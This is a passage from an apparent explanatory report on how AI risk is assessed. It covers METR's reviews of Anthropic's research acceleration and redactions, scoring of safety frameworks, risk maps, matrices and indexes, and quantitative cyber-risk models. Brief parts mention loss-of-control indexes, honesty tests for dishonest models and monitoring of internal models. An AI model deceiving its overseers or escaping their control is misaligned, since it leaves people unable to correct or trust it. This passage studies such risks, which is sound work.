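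METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It left out of its report some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they make the report better evidence about the industry than about any one company. For example, a government couldn't use it to find out which developer had the worst monitoring.

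### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's next large project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines whether AI is speeding up research and development (R&D) at Anthropic. A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

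The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied records of training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw test scores for unreleased models, employee surveys and forecasts of how a future model would perform. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

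METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgment.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

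Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

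AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Anthropic could be raising test scores twice as quickly while its progress in making models useful for messier work has sped up much less.

The speedup for the researchers themselves may be larger than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) separates progress into growth in training compute and improvements in methods. If each used to contribute 0.5 units of progress a year, doubling the total to 2 units while compute still contributes 0.5 would require better methods to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

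Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labor. Tripling that progress without more experiments would take nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten after accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to the estimate of ten times, but both figures are uncertain. METR warned in its review of the February report that people answer such surveys inaccurately, and the estimate of ten would change considerably with a different assumption about the importance of experiments. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential version of the assessment.

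Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important claim in the assessment, but it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Had Anthropic crossed its early-warning threshold?

An early-warning threshold is a result set below the danger level, so that a company can act before reaching that level. According to Cotra, the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026 sets two conditions for the automated research threshold. Progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason.

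In August, Anthropic's public report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

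If an estimate just below two is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true figure is above two is nearly half. Even if Anthropic's reasons for expecting a lower figure reduced that chance to a third, "not yet" would still be misleading. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while risk is still low. METR's concern about the threshold matters because a company that waits until it is certain about a crossing loses the time the warning was meant to provide.

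In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. That isn't certain, partly because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered. If AI was already speeding up research during METR's period, METR's baseline is faster than the policy's, and the true multiple is higher than two. But the policy's rate may have been faster than METR's average, in which case the true multiple is lower.

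Anthropic had also changed its definition of this threshold since the February report. It listed the change in August, which helps, but a series of "crossed" and "not crossed" verdicts is hard to interpret if the definition changes. Companies could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the estimate, its range and the baseline each time, and by scoring new models against both the old and new definitions.

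### What redaction hides

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about research acceleration. The company told METR it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot retrace how it reached them.

| METR publication in 2026 | What METR saw | What companies could do |
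|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Remove their own information or withdraw, but not block the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | The internal risk report | Remove any part or block the review; Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data and interviews | Remove non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

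Anthropic may have found little to remove from the misalignment review because METR had seen only one document. When METR had much deeper access, its conclusion was better informed but harder for the public to check. Counting redactions is therefore a bad way to judge openness, because a company could avoid redactions entirely by never showing an assessor anything sensitive.

Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. A detailed account of which methods speed up research could help every competitor do the same, which might increase the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy and decides what to remove, and outside readers can't tell whether a technical detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

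METR's terms reduce this problem. METR can disclose that a company has made redactions and whether its findings depend on them. Its assessment also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. However, METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another assessor with the same files might have reached a different figure.

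Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they assess. A second team that saw the same evidence and reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's would be a useful check, even if neither team could publish the details.

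### Grading companies from public documents

Researchers without inside access can still compare what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangers it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025.

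The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several concern "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge, it won't be released until its safeguards block a stated share of harmful requests. A good framework would also state how much risk the company accepts and commit the company to pausing if the safeguards fall short. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning, so anyone can dispute an individual score.

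Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
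|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could thus triple its score by copying promises that others had already made. Risk analysis seems to have a different problem, because even the industry's best practices fell far short of the standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown dangers. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to show that they broke a promise.

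The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, including company practices beyond the frameworks. A panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

Such grades may measure disclosure more than safety. A company that publishes an excellent plan and ignores it would score higher on its framework than one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, that their scoring measures the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and that it involves subjective judgment.

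The argument for scoring companies on their public commitments is that these commitments have value of their own. When one company adopts a practice, its competitors find it harder to call the practice impossible. Public scores may also pressure companies that care about their reputation, and repeated scoring can reveal when a company weakens its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened theirs without a clear explanation.

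This is a good argument for using grades to hold companies to their word, but the grades don't measure danger. A company's score could rise from 20% to 40% because it hired a careful policy team, while its internal models became far more capable and its monitoring stayed the same. Changes in a company's score, along with the wording that caused them, are more informative than its rank. The December 2025 scores are also a year old, and at least Anthropic has rewritten parts of its framework since then.

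## How are scattered risks sorted, ranked and mapped?

Test scores, incident records, adoption figures and company reports each cover part of AI risk, and they seldom use the same categories. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide where to send them. Researchers try to help by sorting risks into a common catalogue, ranking them on a grid or combining several measurements into a single score. Cataloguing involves the fewest claims about the risks and is the easiest of the three methods to defend.

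### How to build a map of risks

Many organizations have published lists of AI risks, but the lists only partly overlap. When researchers at MIT compared them, even the most thorough list missed about 30% of the risks in the full set, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. In August 2024 the researchers released a combined database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which began with more than 700 risks from 43 existing taxonomies (sets of categories), according to OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* (2024).

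To make such a map, researchers collect documents, copy out each risk as a separate entry and merge duplicates. They then assign each entry to categories, a step called coding, and look for areas with many entries or none.

The search determines what the map can contain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes the search behind a companion database of mitigations, or measures to reduce risk. The team screened over 12,000 records from academic and other literature and asked 104 experts for suggestions, which produced 90 more documents. It kept 47 documents, each of which had to offer a structured list or framework that applied across sectors, so it excluded work on a single industry, type of AI system or risk. That rule makes the entries easier to compare, but it would exclude even an excellent study of AI in air traffic control.

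Researchers have to judge when to merge similar entries. Suppose one framework lists "deepfake fraud" and another lists "voice-cloning scams". If researchers keep both, they may count one danger twice, but if they merge them, they lose a distinction that a bank's telephone staff might need. The number of entries in a database is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct dangers exist.

The MIT repository codes its entries with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A swindler who clones a voice is a human, intentional cause, while an agent that wipes a hospital's files by mistake is an AI, unintentional one. Both risks arise after deployment and could cost a hospital the same amount, but they need very different remedies. The domain taxonomy sorts entries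 by subject. It had seven domains and 23 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), with "False or misleading information" as a subdomain of "Misinformation".

Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to over 1,700 coded risks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still gave the total as over 1,700 in August 2026.

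### Why a crowded category isn't a likely one

The repository more than doubled in 16 months, but AI risk didn't necessarily double with it. The researchers had read more documents.

Counts of categories within the map need the same caution. Suppose 40 of 50 frameworks mention biased hiring software and only two mention faults in AI that controls dams. This wouldn't establish that biased hiring is more common, though it may well be. Writers copy from earlier lists and find familiar harms easier to describe. A framework that splits privacy into ten risks also adds ten entries where another adds one. Incident records can at least show that a harm has happened, but estimating its probability takes further work.

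An empty area is just as ambiguous. The danger may be negligible, nobody may have studied it, or the people who study it may use different words. Empty areas are more informative when researchers compare two maps. MIT's mitigation database classifies 2,206 measures by what they aim to achieve, how they work, who would carry them out, at what stage, and against which risk. If two risks each had 60 entries in the risk repository, but one had 300 proposed mitigations and the other had five, the second would be worth a closer look.

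An area with five proposed measures might still be better protected than one with 300, if those five are used and work well. The database covers only proposals, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it doesn't show which measures organizations use or how well they work. About half of the 47 documents date from 2025, so the map leans towards what worried people that year.

MIT's researchers worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, to add a third layer. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they matched over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, industries and other subjects. A policymaker could use this to find risks that researchers often discuss but laws rarely mention. The matches don't show whether the laws that do mention a risk reduce it.

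### Risk registers and grids

The usual tool inside an organization is a risk register, a list of the organization's own risks that typically includes a rating, the controls in place and a person responsible for each. Stelling and colleagues quote one AI developer's framework that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by likelihood, severity and observability. The developer then scores each hazard again to show the residual risk, which is what remains after controls.

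Many registers use a grid, or risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Cells are usually red where both are high and green where both are low. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such grids can rank risks wrongly.

To see the problem, suppose a company divides its grid at a 50% yearly chance and a $50 million loss. The company rates a risk high if it is above both lines, medium if it is above one, and low if it is below both.

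| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Grid rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot promises wrong refunds | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| Coding agent deletes client data | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |
| Thief steals a model's weights | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

The agent has more than twice the expected loss of either other risk, but it is the only one rated low. A company that worked through the register from the highest rating to the lowest would deal with it last, while a random order would give it a one-in-three chance of coming first.

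Cox calls grids "worse than useless" in some cases where severe harms are less likely than mild ones. AI risks often follow this pattern, since chatbots constantly make small mistakes and nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, adds that ranking errors can occur even when likelihood and severity are unrelated.

Grids also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. A 60% chance of losing $60 million and a 60% chance of losing $5 billion are both placed in the red corner, although the second expected loss is 83 times the first. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Because people must judge which category an uncertain harm belongs in, two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

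The worst defect for tracking accumulating risk is that a risk can grow a great deal without leaving its cell. If the chance that the agent deletes client data had risen from 10% to 40% over three years, the expected loss would have quadrupled, but the register would still have listed the risk as "low" every year.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that grids have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Better design also helps, though people still make mistakes on comparisons that the grid is supposed to make easy. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which members of the public compared risks using a grid whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. They answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. The UK government used a grid of this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

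Lack of data is a weak reason to use a risk grid, although *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise grids most when they have little or no data. Anyone who can place a risk between 10% and 50% can write that range in the register, and choosing a cell's color without being able to give such a range is unjustified. A grid is a reasonable way to start a discussion, as long as the register keeps the estimates behind each color.

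### Zones that trigger a decision

Colors are more useful when each one commits someone to an action. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, takes this approach. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

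Developers place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. The general rules depend on the developer keeping control of a model after release, but that control ends once the weights are public, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones for open-weight models.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights if even maliciously altered versions would pose acceptable risk |
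| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorization | Restrict or stage the release, for example by starting with vetted researchers |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, co-wrote the open-weight version, so a developer with a stake in these rules helped draft them. It also tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users got access later, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

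Tse and colleagues choose a threshold by considering where people will run the model, who or what could trigger harm, what the model can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. An unchanged model can therefore move from green to yellow because attackers have better tools or because hospitals have fallen behind on repairs. Much accumulating risk arises from such changes around the model, but few other schemes account for them.

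Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgment without giving a formula, so two careful panels could put the same model in different zones. Comparing companies is even harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that frontier developers have set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification and large differences in scope. It proposes translating these thresholds into common numerical minimums for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, and also proposes what evidence an auditor would need.

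Using zones can also lead people to judge one release at a time. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open-weight model with what is already available, since a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so no single comparison would show the build-up of small steps that worried Vredenburgh. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed where the threshold should be. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in January 2025, would make the build-up easier to see.

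### Composite indexes

A composite index is a single score made by weighting and adding several indicators. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform produces one for each of four domains: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers.

The platform gives models a capability score and a safety score. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of that report, presents the resulting risk indexes without the formula behind them. A simple formula of this type, for illustration, would be:

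risk index = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 80 would get an index of 18, and so would a much weaker model with a capability of 30 and a safety score of 40. The two would be equally risky only while the stronger model's safeguards held. If someone removed them, its index would rise to 90, while the weaker model's could reach only 30. An index like this therefore suits closed models better than open-weight ones, and readers should look at both scores as well as the result.

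In the first report, the highest index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31% for cyber offense, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These record highs, like the lines on AISI's charts, can't fall even when later models improve. Some developers' models had improved. The indexes for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then declined in three of the domains, while those for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

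The loss-of-control figure needs the most caution because nobody can test directly for such a disaster. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning. On one honesty test, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. But a dishonest model is still several steps away from one that escapes human control.

The first-quarter 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to its headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The platform's second version came out on July 19, and Concordia AI announced that risk indexes had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

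That is much larger than the rises of 17% to 50% in the first report, but it may not mean the danger is several times as great. In the illustrative formula, if a model's capability stays at 90 while its safety score falls from 95 to 80, the result rises fourfold, from 4.5 to 18. The second version may also use different tests, which would make the two sets of figures hard to compare.

### How weights decide the ranking

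Adding domains together creates a further problem. Suppose two models have the following risk scores, where higher is worse.

| | Cyber risk | Biological risk | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 46.5 |

Model A ranks as riskier than model B when cyber and biological risk get equal weight. If biological risk gets a weight of 0.7, because an epidemic could kill more people than a cyberattack, B ranks as riskier, even though neither model has changed. A ranks as riskier whenever cyber risk gets more than about 45% of the weight.

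Choosing equal weights is still a judgment, because it assumes that a point of cyber risk matters as much as a point of biological risk. Weighting can also be unintentional. If an index averages six cyber tests and two biological ones, cyber risk gets three quarters of the weight. The kind of average affects the result too. With equal weights and a geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, B leads by about 47 to 40.

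The press and campaigners tend to drop these details. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the "current safest frontier model" because it had the lowest score on one dashboard's risk index. The score shows only that the model ranked lowest on that index, though it may also have been the safest. The same caution applies to company grades, since the Future of Life Institute's latest grades combine 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

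A total can also hide growth in one type of risk. If model A's successor scored 60 on cyber risk and 40 on biological risk, the equally weighted total would still be 50, even though the biological risk score had doubled.

### When to leave out the total

A map without a total score works better when different people deal with different hazards. A biosecurity agency needs the biological score and can't use an average that includes cyberattacks. Leaving out the total also works better when one hazard could be catastrophic, because good results elsewhere shouldn't offset a bad result on that hazard. Gray Swan publishes separate benchmark results for nine risk areas so that they can be read this way.

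The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks by the response they need. Harms that are frequent and spread quickly need fast containment. Harms that build up slowly need sustained monitoring and early adjustment, and those that might be widespread and irreversible need tests and thresholds before deployment. This gives slowly accumulating harms their own category, whereas a grid that multiplies likelihood by severity would probably rate each small step as low risk.

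The same report uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, but the results are not meant to be read as a ranking. Most countries did relatively well on institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Averaging the indicators would have let higher scores on institutions offset lower scores on reporting.

Defenders of indexes answer that somebody has to make the trade-off. A government with one budget, or a hospital choosing between models A and B, must decide how much cyber risk to accept for less biological risk. Without an index, officials make that choice in their heads, where nobody can inspect the weights. There is also evidence that simple formulas can do better than intuition. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), which criticizes most scoring methods,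 makes this point but adds that people must validate the formula by checking its predictions against what happens.

Researchers could try that for cyber risk by checking whether models with high scores turn up in more attacks. They can't do it for AI-assisted epidemics, because they have no data on them. The case for an index is therefore good for frequent harms but poor for rare, extreme ones, where the choice of weights matters most. A publisher who wants a total anyway should print the separate scores beside it, along with the weight at which the ranking flips. If a hospital knows that model A is riskier only when cyber risk gets more than 45% of the weight, it can decide how to rank the models by asking which kind of attack it fears more.

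## How is mixed evidence turned into an estimate of risk?

A composite index can rank one AI model as riskier than another, but a score of 50 doesn't show how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. To estimate these, researchers need a risk model, which is an explicit chain of steps from a cause to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Test scores, incident records and usage data supply some of the numbers, and experts estimate the rest.

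### Six steps from a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The modelers begin by choosing scenarios. A cyberattack scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For example, a gang might lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. The modelers' lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, common in the past and likely to change with AI. They then break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

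The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the harm to expect if attackers get no help from AI. The modelers base it mainly on records of past attacks, and a specialist reviews it. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three, an encouraging result, though they tested only one reviewer.

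Next, the modelers choose benchmarks with tasks that resemble parts of the attack, to use as indicators of what AI can do. In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI adds to the risk. For example, they might consider the hardest coding task that a model can reliably do, and estimate how likely a gang with that model would be to write working malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, the modelers can use its benchmark results to look up the estimated effect. The last step combines all the estimates in a computer simulation.

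Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. That makes 100 attempts and ten successes a year, so the expected annual harm is $20 million. Now suppose experts think AI would change three of these four quantities.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
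| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm each year | $20 million | $45 million |

The three changes look modest, but together they more than double the harm (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.25). The chance that an attack succeeds is also a product, found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If an attack has four necessary steps, with chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time. AI could raise that to 15% by improving one step from 50% to 75%. A defender who knew which step that was would know where to spend money, which may be more useful than knowing the total risk.

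### What the simulation adds

Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the harm and repeats this thousands of times. Modelers use the resulting spread of totals to estimate, for example, the chance that expected harm exceeds $100 million.

The estimate depends on whether the success rate and the damage per success are correlated. For the 150 attempts in the example with AI, suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and the damage per success is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million. The averages are still 15% and $2 million. If the two are unrelated, the four equally likely totals are $7.5 million, $22.5 million, $37.5 million and $112.5 million, with an average of $45 million. But AI that helps attackers break in more often may also help them do more damage. If the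 high values always occur together, only the lowest and highest totals are possible. The average then rises to $60 million, and the chance of exceeding $100 million rises from 25% to 50%.

Murray and colleagues allow for some of these links, for instance by asking experts to assume that the earlier steps of an attack have succeeded. But they don't model the chance that more people will try an attack once it works more often, so their totals could be too low.

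Rare disasters are another reason the totals could be too low. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $101 million, the average is $2 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack would estimate $1 million, half the true average. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five different experts.

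In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm, with the largest increase in phishing. In some models, the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Expected harm fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average. So at least part of the fall is probably an artifact of the method.

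In the ransomware model for small companies, human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

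This is a serious problem for the other eight models, since no human panel checked their totals. One expert did review the simulated estimates for implausible values. The models also assume that every attacker has an AI without working safeguards and that no new defenses appear, which raises the results. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

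### Collecting and pooling judgments

The SaferAI studies collect experts' estimates with a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and privately revise their answers. This avoids asking the group to agree on a number in a meeting, which gives too much weight to whoever is most senior or most confident.

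To pool the answers, the simulation picks one expert at random for each run, with equal weight for every expert, and uses all of that expert's estimates. It keeps each expert's estimates together because mixing one expert's success rate with another's damage figure could describe a situation that neither thinks is possible.

The spread in a pooled estimate comes from both each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. If one expert is confident that a risk is about 5% and another is confident that it is about 45%, their average is 25%, which neither believes. Discussion could help them, because they may be assuming different things about how attackers work. Two experts who each say "anywhere from 5% to 45%" also average 25%, but they need more data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of AI forecasts, found that individual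 uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the variation.

Experts who disagree with the rest of their group should usually be less certain and give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues checked this in the ransomware study. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of that expert's range was 0.08 for one expert and as high as 0.8 for another, so some hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Agreement wouldn't prove the group right either, because all nine experts could share the same mistaken belief.

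The choice of average can matter more than any of this. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean is 9.3%. The mean is higher mostly because of the 40% answer, and the median would be the same however extreme that answer was. A government that wants to know what a typical expert thinks should use the median. If it wants to give some weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right, the mean is better. Anyone reporting a headline figure should state which average it is.

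### Counting the same evidence twice

When new evidence arrives, researchers usually update their estimate using Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. They multiply the earlier odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model can run a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. The model then passes a test that 60% of models with this ability would pass, but only 20% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. If the model passes a second, independent test that is equally informative, the odds become 9 to 9 and the probability rises to 50%.

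Now suppose the second finding is a news article about the first test. The article adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 25%. A researcher who counted it as new evidence would wrongly double the estimate.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One test | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent tests | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Two reports of one test | 3 to 9 | 25% |

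Real cases are usually harder to spot. A company's test result may appear in its own report, then in a composite index, and then in the answers of experts who have read both. Two incident databases may rely on the same newspaper story. Evidence can also overlap partially. If the second test used many of the same skills as the first, passing it might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for a model that had already passed the first. The probability would then be 33%. Researchers can reduce double counting by tracing each finding back to the original test or event before using it, and by asking how surprising it would be to someone who already knew the other findings.

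### A standing panel of forecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Repeating the survey lets researchers see how opinions change and, eventually, whose forecasts were right.

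Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to arise from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

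The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
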